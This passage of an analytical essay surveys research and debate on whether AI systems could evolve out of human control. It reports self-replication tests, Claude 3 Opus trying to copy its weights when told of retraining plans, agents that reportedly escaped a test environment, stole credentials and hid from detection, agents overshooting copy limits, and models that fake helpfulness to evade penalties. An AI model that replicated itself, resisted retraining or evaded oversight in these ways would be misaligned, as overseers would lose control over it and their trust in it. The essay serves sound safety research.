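Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous if AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such AIs would be like domesticated animals that escape, choose their own mates and go feral, so that breeders no longer control how they evolve. The AIs could come to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich add that this evolution might not be blind, since intelligent AIs could plan their own successors. But if the AIs planned for growth, they would still expand, through foresight instead of selection, and the humans competing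 with them would be no better off.

### Markets as breeders

Companies also have to sell the AIs they breed, and competition between them can produce results that nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich answer this worry with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete for customers, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an accident can ruin an airline's reputation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although some early critics expected competition to make it more dangerous.

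Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from these technologies. Regulators can concentrate on the few well-understood ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many different ways. Engineers also understand much less about how AI works than about how reactors work. Boudry and Friederich reply that people bred plants and animals long before they understood heredity. The results were sometimes bad, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous, but ignorance of heredity didn't make the selection blind.

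The comparison with airlines depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. Passengers are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline. Customers of an AI company may not mind a system that deceives other people on their behalf. They may also keep choosing one that flatters them, even if nobody intended to select for flattery. Darwin described a similar process in farming, which he called unconscious selection, where people can change a breed without meaning to, just by keeping the animals they like. An AI that only appears useful could spread this way even if humans made every choice.

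### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *PNAS* in April 2026, warns that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

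Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that this is essentially the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. He takes selection seriously as a danger, and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a magazine version of the essay, he calls it a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures. He considers the argument from foresight weaker because it relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

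Tierra is an example of an ecosystem. In this simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, even though Tierra was sealed off from other computers. Müller and colleagues think some methods of AI development, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving toward this kind of ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring only if they do well on coding tests that humans chose.

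Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich largely assume central control over selection, although anyone can download an open model, change it and pass it on. A company may select for docility, but social platforms may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that this amounts to having many breeders, as in medieval farming, and that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI instead of one selfish kind.

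People favor different traits when choosing AI systems, but some traits could appeal to nearly everyone. A trading firm and a hacker might both prefer an AI that gets things done without asking for permission. If so, that trait could become common even though the people choosing agreed on nothing else.

### Whether breeding for ability stays safe

Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals fails. Breeders have selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy they are to control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's statement about the paper, developers will instead select AIs for cognitive ability. That could narrow the intelligence gap that lets people keep control.

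Price's formula can express the disagreement. If more able systems tend to be harder to control, and developers keep the more able ones, then the covariance term for controllability is negative and control weakens with each round of selection. For coat colour the covariance is roughly zero. Boudry thinks it is also roughly zero for intelligence, because developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control.

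But a chess program can only play chess, and it has no information about the people who run it. Boudry and Friederich themselves report that many people expect developers to build AIs that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. Greater ability could make those systems harder to control, even though it has not done so for chess programs.

Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong incentives to improve their models' behaviour, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. How reassuring those scores are depends on the tests. Boudry later condensed these points into a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AIs from the outside, by how they behave, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For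 example, if a system fails badly once in a million tasks, testers who run 10,000 tasks have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders also judged animals from the outside for millennia, without knowing any genetics. This shows that breeding can work without such knowledge, but a mistake with an AI can affect people wherever it is used, because every copy has the same flaw, while a dog with an unexpected temper can bite only the people around it.

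### Hidden traits and imperfect control

An AI that understood how people select systems might hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection close to circular, because an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. But selection always acts on variants that first arose in some other way. If training occasionally produced selfish AIs, tests could favour those that hid their selfishness over those that didn't. Their stronger argument is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

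The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. How well this applies to AI depends on what the control removes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate models tend to resist control, and nine of them show it in tests. Once developers discard those nine, the share of resisters falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Tests can't detect the remaining resister, but it has no advantage over the 990 docile models, which also passed, so it will spread only if it is also more useful or seems to be.

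An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria whether or not they do any harm, which leaves their food and space to the resistant ones. The comparison with antibiotics therefore better fits attempts to wipe out AIs that already copy themselves freely, because any AI that survives no longer has to compete with the others.

### How near the ecosystem scenario is

Everyone in this exchange thinks AI evolving outside human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues don't claim that such evolution has begun, and Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually. They still disagree about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be.

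In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Their original paper had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while humans have always controlled AI's reproduction. They answered that they had instead meant that people already knew how new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated the risk more strictly.

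An ecosystem requires more than a system that copies itself. The copies also have to differ in ways that they pass on, and they need somewhere to run for many generations. An exact copy of a model adds no variation, but an agent could rewrite its own instructions as it spread. The prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets show that selection can act on differences in instructions alone.

One commenter on Boudry's rejoinder pointed to an incident in which agents running OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By this account, the agents stole credentials and set up many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. The commenter took this to mean that no clear boundary remains between domesticated and feral AI. The incident shows that agents can operate where nobody has allowed them to, but the account doesn't describe varied copies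 competing over generations.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't make much use of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that can't evolve by itself might evolve as part of a larger network of agents. Without an agreed measure, people can disagree about whether an incident is an early stage of an ecosystem or a failure of computer security.

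If some AIs went feral, Boudry would expect a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and people would have well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones. Boudry acknowledges that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but attributes this to our much greater intelligence and technology. One commenter added that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into them, so feral AIs might start out fairly docile. They would stay that way only as long as docility didn't slow their spread.

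The research centre is more pessimistic. It argues that because AIs and people depend on some of the same resources, an efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Like the argument about growers, this depends on whether the AIs could take those resources or prevent people from replacing what they use up. Boudry's evidence about parasites doesn't rule this out, because a parasite can take a great deal from its host without killing it.

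### Traits that spread during training

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives another reason to expect little ambition from language models. Living things have to keep taking in energy and repairing themselves, and selection has given them preferences that protect this process. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Language models have no such process to protect. They produce answers for others, so selection favours models that please people. Heylighen concludes that language models have no drive to survive or compete for resources.

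This seems reasonable for a chatbot whose owner pays for its servers. It is less convincing for an agent that would have to earn money to keep running, because it would depend on a steady supply of resources much as an animal does.

Boudry argues that a desire for dominance or self-preservation must come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Training may be another source. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If we treat the possible answers as a population, with each answer's probability as its share, then selection takes place inside a single model, without rival companies or customers.

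*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's formula to this process. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The actions also had a trait that correlated with this measure but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common if the correlation was positive and less common if it was negative, and the formula predicted the changes very closely. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, whatever its correlation with reward.

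Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60 percent of the correct answers are long, compared with 40 percent of the wrong ones. Half of all its answers are then long. If training makes correct answers twice as common as wrong ones, the share of long answers rises to about 53 percent. It reaches 60 percent once every answer is correct, even though length never affected the grade. A desire for self-preservation could spread in the same way if the answers that score well also tend to display it, but this example doesn't show that it would.

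More varied training may favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis and supports it with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at first. As a rough illustration, suppose each training example multiplies the odds of every strategy that succeeds on it by 1.01, and that a habit suited to one kind of task starts out a thousand times as likely as reward-seeking. After 1,000 examples of that task, the habit is still a thousand times as likely, because both have gained equally. If training instead spreads the 1,000 examples evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, every habit gains from only ten examples. Reward-seeking gains from all 1,000 and ends up about 19 times as likely as any one habit.

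The tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning still matter. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which can give those tendencies an advantage during training.

Training can make a trait more common in a model's answers without making the model expand, because it doesn't give the model more copies, resources or territory. Expansion begins when the developer copies the finished model and people choose it over others, and they choose all its traits together. Reward-seeking might help a model spread if it came with greater ability, or slow its spread if customers caught the model faking its results. So if a widely used model has some trait, we can't conclude that the trait helped it spread. The trait may have become common during training, before anyone outside the company could choose the model.

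## Models and tests of AI populations

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) worked out when AI systems that spend resources on people can survive selection, even though this leaves them less for making copies of themselves. Their model contains a human population and an AI population that affect each other's growth. The AI population consists of competing lineages, each made up of copies of one design, and people influence which lineages recover after something goes wrong.

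### Helping people as insurance

In each generation, a copy either helps people or puts all its resources into replication. Helping uses a fraction *c* of the resources that would otherwise go to making new copies. The fraction *f* of a lineage's copies that help is heritable.

The copies in a lineage run on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and often on the same infrastructure, so one flaw or power cut can stop all of them at once. Let *p* now be the chance of such a failure in any generation. Suppose that people then restore only the copies that helped, and that no copy can restore itself. The lineage multiplies by *m*(1 − *cf*) in a normal generation and by *hf* after a failure, where *m* is the number of successors a copy can normally pay for and *h* is the number people provide for each copy they restore. Its expected logarithmic growth is

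$$I(f) = p\log(hf) + (1-p)\log\bigl(m(1-cf)\bigr),$$

which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or when every copy helps if *p*/*c* is more than 1.

If failures occur in one generation in twenty and helping takes a tenth of a copy's resources, selection favours a lineage in which half of the copies help. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. If every copy helps, the lineage recovers best from failures but grows more slowly between them. The lineage in which half help resembles the one that planted for both wet and dry years in Lo and Zhao's earlier model, and it needs no foresight.

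Helping people spreads among AI lineages only if people direct their support toward the copies that helped. If people become richer and then restore every lineage alike, the lineages that never helped get the same benefit without giving anything up.

People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. Let *s* be the chance that they reward a copy that helped, and 1 − *s* the chance that they reward one that didn't. If the reward is a fraction *B* of what a copy normally earns, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps whenever

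$$(2s-1)B \ge c.$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. Hendrycks argued that relatedness between humans and AIs is practically zero, but accurate rewards could have the same effect. If people are right 90 percent of the time and helping takes a tenth of a copy's resources, the reward has to be at least an eighth of normal earnings.

### Accuracy and dependence

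Without such rewards, everything depends on restoration. People will sometimes restore the wrong copies, and some lineages may be able to restore themselves. Let *s* be the accuracy of restoration, and let *a* be the lineage's own capacity for restoration as a fraction of the human capacity. The favoured share of helpful copies becomes

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s+a)}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative. With the same failure rate and cost of helping as before, the shares are:

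| Accuracy of human restoration | No self-restoration | 10% of human capacity | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 26% | 14% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros reflect two thresholds. Even if the AI depends completely on people, helping survives only if they are right more than about 74 percent of the time. Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once the AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about 53 percent of human capacity. Both thresholds become stricter when failures are rarer, because insurance is then worth less. With one failure in fifty generations, people have to be right more than 86 percent of the time, and the AI's capacity has to stay below 20 percent of theirs.

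Hendrycks expected AIs to stop cooperating once people had little to offer them. The model supports this, but the turning point comes earlier than one might think, because cooperation can stop benefiting AIs while people are still much better than AIs at restoring AI.

### How selection can undermine helping

Selection can also push a population across these thresholds. A lineage might put resources into repairing itself instead of helping people. Suppose people are 95 percent accurate, helping again takes a tenth of a copy's resources, and the human capacity counts as one unit. Each unit of resources spent on helping then brings nine extra units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair brings fewer than nine, selection favours helping, and with one failure in twenty generations about 45 percent of copies help. If it brings more than nine, the favoured share of helpers drops abruptly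 to zero, and the lineage protects itself through self-repair instead.

Dependence can also weaken without new technology. Suppose people always choose correctly but can provide only a fixed amount of restoration. A lineage with a tenth of the human capacity for restoration initially has 41 percent of its copies helping. If the AI population grows sixfold, each copy can expect only a sixth as much restoration from people. The lineage's capacity to restore itself is then 60 percent of the human capacity, and helping is no longer worthwhile. This loss becomes permanent if the AI can keep growing without human support. Otherwise, failures shrink the population until human support is worth having again, and helping returns.

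Accuracy may also decline, because it depends on people checking what each AI did. In the model, some people inherit a tendency to check, while others restore copies at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, checkers bear the burden alone and leave fewer descendants, so checking eventually dies out. If checkers get some extra benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to make the AI more helpful.

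The part about inheritance is hard to take literally, because companies and governments make most decisions about which AI systems to restore, and they can change their policies much faster than human generations pass. But companies also have an incentive to let others do the checking, and that incentive can spread without genetic inheritance.

### Enough help to persist but too little to survive

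An AI lineage may help people some of the time and harm them the rest of the time. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies raise human population growth, that self-directed copies lower it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If one helpful copy does as much good as one self-directed copy does harm, and AI's influence can increase without limit, the human population will eventually shrink unless more than half of the copies help.

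No share in the table is above half. When accuracy is 90 percent and self-restoration is at 10 percent of human capacity, selection favours helping in 26 percent of copies indefinitely. If the AI can also outgrow people without their support, the human population still falls toward zero.

A completely dependent AI population can't do this. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer copies, and the next failures shrink the AI population. The human population then recovers, and the AI population can grow again. Dependence therefore gives people some protection even if the AI isn't helpful enough for them to thrive beside it.

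Chance matters more when AI has some capacity to restore itself and human capacity grows with the human population. Lo and Zhao ran such a case 1,000 times from the same starting point. In 52 percent of runs, people became numerous enough within ten human generations to make the AI sufficiently helpful. In one run that ended badly, the AI failed only once in the first human generation, compared with five times in a run that ended well. With fewer failures, the AI population grew before people were numerous enough to influence it.

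The conclusion about survival depends heavily on the harm, which the model assumes rather than derives from a contest over land or energy. Lo and Zhao offer their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. Lineages in the model also never run out of computing power, because a normal generation multiplies them by the same factor however many copies already exist. The model is therefore better evidence about when selection preserves helpfulness than about whether competition for resources produces expansion.

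### Penalties and what follows them

People can also act as breeders and limit the replication of AIs that don't help. Lo and Zhao find that stronger penalties don't always lead to more helpful AI. Suppose helping takes 10 percent of a copy's resources, faking it takes 15 percent, and escaping human control takes 20 percent. If people misjudge one copy in ten, a penalty that removes less than about 12 percent of a copy's offspring is too weak to make helping worthwhile. Above about 56 percent, faking does better than helping, because helpful copies are still sometimes penalised by mistake and successful fakers aren't.

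Helpfulness established in this way can fade after the penalties end. If helping takes 5 percent of resources and people no longer favour helpful copies, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed AIs falls to about 8 percent of its earlier value within 50 AI generations, or about one human generation in the model.

The decline is slower if people continue to favour helpful copies. In three simulations where they did, at least 87 percent of AI behaviour was still helpful during the first human generation, although selection would eventually reduce that share to between 20 and 48 percent. A population observed soon after controls end could therefore look much safer than it will become.

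### A critical number of collaborators

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a population of unauthorised agents would grow at all. They count only active agents that can help add others, so a copied file doesn't count. If *N* is the number of agents, their equation for agents that work separately is

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu),$$

where τ is the time an attempt takes, *q* is its chance of success, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the meantime.

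The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. If a tenth of the agents disappear during each interval (μ = 0.1) and every success adds two (κ = 2), the threshold is 5 percent. This is true for a population of any size, so if each agent succeeds 4 percent of the time, a population of ten or a thousand will shrink.

This changes if the agents collaborate on one attempt and a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a success then adds agents in proportion to the group's size, and that the chance of success rises as

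$$q(N) = 1-(1-q_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where $q_0$ is the chance measured in a group of $N_0$ agents and β is the gain from collaboration. There is now a critical population size. Below it the group shrinks, and above it the group grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

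In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to grow. With β at 0.035, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent, and the critical size is about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that a thousand would shrink too. If β were twice as large, the critical size would be only about 86, so small errors in measuring β greatly change the estimated critical size.

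Little evidence exists about β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a computer-security test and got β values from 0.025 to 0.069. Each fit used only three group sizes, and the test didn't measure whether agents could add others. Larger groups may also work badly together. In a version of the formula where extra agents eventually get in each other's way, the example population grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,600 members.

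### Adding scarcity to the growth equation

The equation assumes that machines and other resources never run short, so in the main version a population that passes the critical size keeps growing indefinitely. The assumption may be reasonable early on, but it leaves out competition for those resources.

A simple change to the version without collaboration brings it back. Suppose each success adds two agents when every suitable machine is free, and proportionately fewer as the machines fill up. A population that succeeds 10 percent of the time and loses a tenth of its agents per interval stops growing when half of the machines are still free. A rival with the same losses that succeeds 20 percent of the time can keep growing until only a quarter are free. By then the first population is losing agents twice as fast as it adds them, and it disappears.

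This is the *R\** rule from the plankton tank, with free machines in place of the nutrient. A population can win by spreading faster or by losing fewer agents. Halving the losses helps as much as doubling the chance of success, so a population that is very hard to remove can displace one that is better at spreading. In this case robustness leads to expansion, because every agent that survives can keep adding others.

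Collaboration could work against such a takeover. A new and better variant usually starts as a single copy. If it collaborates only with its own kind, it may be far below its critical size while the established population is far above its own. Selection would then favour the established population until the new variant arrived in large numbers or learned to work with the others.

### Copying on instruction

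Most tests of self-replication measure whether an AI can copy itself when told to. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two language models succeeded in more than half of their trials. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the success rate rose from 10 percent to 70 percent as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. Researchers gave the models the goal of copying themselves but no detailed procedure for doing it.

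The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, which separately tests the component skills of self-replication, including obtaining resources, copying a model and keeping the copy running. When AISI introduced the benchmark, it tested five leading models and found that they succeeded on many components but didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and a model that can do each step separately may fail to do them all in a row.

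*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps together. Agents had to break into a test machine that had a known type of weakness and no defences, then install a working copy of a model on it. Excluding runs in which a model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent. The newest model in the comparison came out in March 2026, so the best current models would probably do better.

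The 81 percent comes from Claude installing a different, smaller model that anyone can download, because Claude can't access its own weights. When that smaller model had to install a copy of itself, it succeeded in 19 percent of runs. The best result for a model copying itself was 33 percent. A lineage's growth depends on what the copies can do, and the model Claude installed was much less capable than Claude.

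### Copying under threat

An AI might copy itself without a direct order if it is about to lose something. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boxuan Zhang and others, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that described plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

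In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put agents in a setting where an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service they ran. To complete the task, an agent had to set up a separate copy that the process wouldn't shut down. Of 21 model variants, 18 launched at least one extra copy in some of their runs, but 14 never completed the task. The best variant completed it 70 percent of the time.

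Some agents expanded far more than they needed to. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded the researchers' limit of three copies in 90 percent of runs but completed the task in only 40 percent. Continuing losses can therefore lead to expansion even when it doesn't solve the problem, as when a state keeps adding troops on a border it can't hold.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the threat, because the instructions told each agent to keep its service available and to respond if copies began to disappear, so making copies was a way of doing its job. The agents also mostly reacted to losses they could already see, which requires less foresight than preparing for a rival that hasn't arrived. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and the newest models may behave differently. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the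 measured ability rose.

### A lineage that sustains itself

A lineage sustains itself only if its copies replicate at least as fast as they disappear. Air and colleagues came closest to testing this. In one experiment, a model copied itself to a second machine, that copy copied itself to a third, and the third copied itself to a fourth before the researchers stopped the run. No human helped after the first instruction.

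Success was less common in their larger set of trials. Excluding refusals, copies succeeded in 9 percent of attempts at the second link of the chain and 6 percent at the third. At 6 percent, a copy would have to last through about 17 attempts, on average, to replace itself once. No one was trying to shut the copies down, and the researchers had supplied the target machines. Outside a test, agents would have to find machines with suitable hardware, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

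Every copy in the chain received the same weights and instructions, so selection had almost no variation to act on. These experiments show that AI can increase its number of copies, but no two lineages competed for the same machines in any of them.

### Agents in survival games

Simulations with language-model agents include rivals. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a small grid with food and tokens. The agents could gather, move, trade, rest, train or attack. Each agent used up a certain amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and died if it ran out.

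Trade was most common when food was moderately scarce. The agents made 11 or 12 trades at an upkeep of 2, 29 at an upkeep of 5 and only 8 at an upkeep of 7, when most died early. Attacks fell from 76 and 85 in the two games with the lowest upkeep to 19 in the game with an upkeep of 7. Much of that drop is due to the shorter game, but attacks also made up a slightly smaller share of all actions, so greater scarcity didn't make these agents more aggressive.

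In another version, agents competed for mates. Half could propose reproduction, and the other half decided whether to accept. The agents made no attacks, compared with 76 in a game where agents competed only to survive. Pasichnyk suggests that the agents considered attacking potential mates counterproductive.

This might be right, but the comparison changed several things at once. The game with mating used a smaller grid and lasted 40 turns instead of 60. Agents could also send messages and reproduce, which gave them other things to do. Upkeep, the food each agent had to use up, was 2 in both games, so it can't explain the difference. Pasichnyk ran the mating version only once, so chance may also have contributed.

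Selection can't explain it either, because 17 attempts at reproduction yielded only three offspring and agents didn't learn strategies from earlier games. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets changed over 25 rounds because some prompts spread and others disappeared, whereas here the same model behaved differently as soon as the description of its situation changed.

The model's training text probably matters a great deal. Pasichnyk calls it a kind of "genetic memory" because the prompts contained no advice on strategy. Claude's training text presumably included many stories in which starving people fight and courting people don't, and Claude may have continued the kind of story that its prompt resembled. Other models may have learned different habits. Pasichnyk reports that in an experiment credited to Xie and others, GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked more than 80 percent of the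 time under scarcity.

Researchers could test this by keeping the rules the same and changing the words, such as renaming "attack" to "action 4" and "food" to "points". An agent that had worked out which actions were rewarded would behave much as before, while one that was following a familiar story would behave differently. Researchers could also make attacking useless in a game described as a fight for survival, and see how long the agents kept attacking.

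Behaviour learned from training text can still have effects outside the simulation, because agents there were trained on the same text. But aggression learned this way would be weak evidence that competition itself produces aggression, since the agents would have had the tendency before they competed. In a longer game where offspring inherited their parents' strategies, selection could favour this aggression or remove it.

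## Whether coordination can hold selection back

Whether selection favors expansion depends on what gets rewarded in a population, and people can sometimes change that. Breeders do so with dogs, and people could do it with AI systems by supporting the helpful ones. Changing the rewards is harder when competitors have no authority over them and have to restrain each other.

### How competition could remove what people value

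*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could keep producing complex, intelligent systems while eliminating everything people care about. In both, people can upload themselves by running a copy of their mind on a computer.

In one scenario, uploads find it more efficient to hire specialised modules than to do everything themselves. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to run its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a wealthy society of clever machinery in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, because humour, friendship and games no longer help anyone compete.

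Bostrom argued that past progress is poor evidence against either outcome, though he predicted neither. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and people have far fewer children than they could support. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers could soon catch up with any growth in wealth. Bostrom also thought a trusted auditor could probably confirm someone's abilities with much less waste than displays such as art and play, so these might not survive as ways of showing off.

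Rivals could displace agents who value such things, or only dilute them. Bostrom considered even dilution a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile. Unlike a thermostat, someone who wants as much happiness as possible loses something with every galaxy that goes to a rival.

### Why Bostrom thinks a singleton is necessary

One remedy would be to prevent harmful variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop copying mistakes. But people also change as they learn and acquire new abilities, so preventing every unwanted variant might require a society that never changes. Some people alive today would also happily give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves.

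Bostrom therefore preferred to change which types succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the hobbyists who avoid it. Suppose outsourcers and hobbyists each own half of a country's wealth, and the outsourcers' wealth grows by 2 percent per cycle while the hobbyists' grows by 1.5 percent. Without a tax, the hobbyists' share keeps shrinking. If the government takes 0.25 percent of the outsourcers' wealth each cycle and gives it to the hobbyists, both groups' wealth grows by 1.75 percent and their shares stay constant.

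But a neighbouring country with only outsourcers still grows by 2 percent, so the first country's wealth halves relative to its neighbour's about every 280 cycles. Selection continues between the countries even though it has stopped within the first one. Bostrom added that foresight could speed this up, since a country that expects to fall behind may abolish the tax before another country has overtaken it.

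Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could steer evolution in the long run. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy. A singleton could accept slower growth because it would have no neighbour to outgrow it.

The argument is strong if those who fall behind eventually lose what they have. But if borders are easy to defend, the country could keep its hobbyists indefinitely while its share of the world's wealth shrank. The claim also depends on what counts as a singleton, which Bostrom defines broadly enough to include a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. The norm that has helped small states survive since 1945 resembles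 such a code, although states sometimes break it. Under this definition, the claim is nearly equivalent to the idea that only worldwide coordination can stop worldwide competition. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer one ruler to an agreement among many.

### Concentrated power and expansion without rivals

An authority that can prevent any threat to its supremacy can also prevent people from removing it. Carlsmith compares this kind of control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. People who favour central control tend to imagine the version they would choose, but they might get a totalitarian or incompetent one, or one that ends experiment and learning.

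Bostrom argues that a singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules. It would still have to notice such threats early, which probably requires a lot of surveillance. Bostrom expected better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create. The same technologies would also make a bad one harder to remove.

A singleton might also expand, even though it would face no selection for growth. The chess robot faced none either, and it still sought more computers. Bostrom's standard treats unused resources as a lost opportunity, which gives a well-meaning singleton a reason to grow. As it grew, the singleton would have to control every new settlement, since a colony it couldn't supervise might become a rival. Supervising distant colonies would be difficult because messages between stars take years. The singleton could forbid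 colonization instead, but then it would have to stop everyone who wanted to leave.

Still, without a race, it could settle each star system slowly and use the resources there, instead of burning them to reach the next system sooner, as Hanson's colonists do.

### How bodies restrain their cells

Animal bodies are an example of very large-scale coordination. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, whose distant ancestors were single-celled organisms that usually gained by dividing faster. Most of the time, the cells in a body divide only as much as the body needs.

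Animal bodies can hold back selection for cheating cells partly because nearly every animal starts as a single cell. Suppose a tenth of all cells are cheats, which leave twice as many descendants as their neighbours but do no work for the body. If every new body forms from a large random mixture of cells, each starts with about 10 percent cheats, and that share rises to 18 percent as the cheats outgrow the others. All the bodies suffer equally, so competition between bodies can't reverse the increase. But if each body grows from one cell, a tenth of the bodies consist entirely of cheats and fail, while the rest contain none.

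When a multicellular body doesn't start from a single cell, some strains can reproduce at the expense of others, as in the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. Its cells live separately until food runs out, then gather to form a ball of spores on top of a stalk. The stalk cells die. When different strains gather together, some get more than their share of the spores and leave the others to build the stalk.

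Many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will become eggs or sperm, early in development. A skin cell that starts dividing rapidly may produce many skin cells, but none of them will pass the change on to the animal's offspring.

Mutations still occur during an animal's life, so bodies also limit which cells divide and survive. Most cells divide only when other cells send them growth signals, and many stop when they are crowded. A cell with badly damaged DNA may destroy itself, and immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that don't.

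### Cancer and competition between bodies

Cancer develops when a line of cells accumulates mutations that let it escape these controls. One mutation might let the cells divide without a growth signal, and another might disable self-destruction. The cells in a tumour meet Lewontin's conditions, so they evolve inside the body. About one person in five develops cancer at some point. Most cases occur after people have had their children, when selection for better policing is weak.

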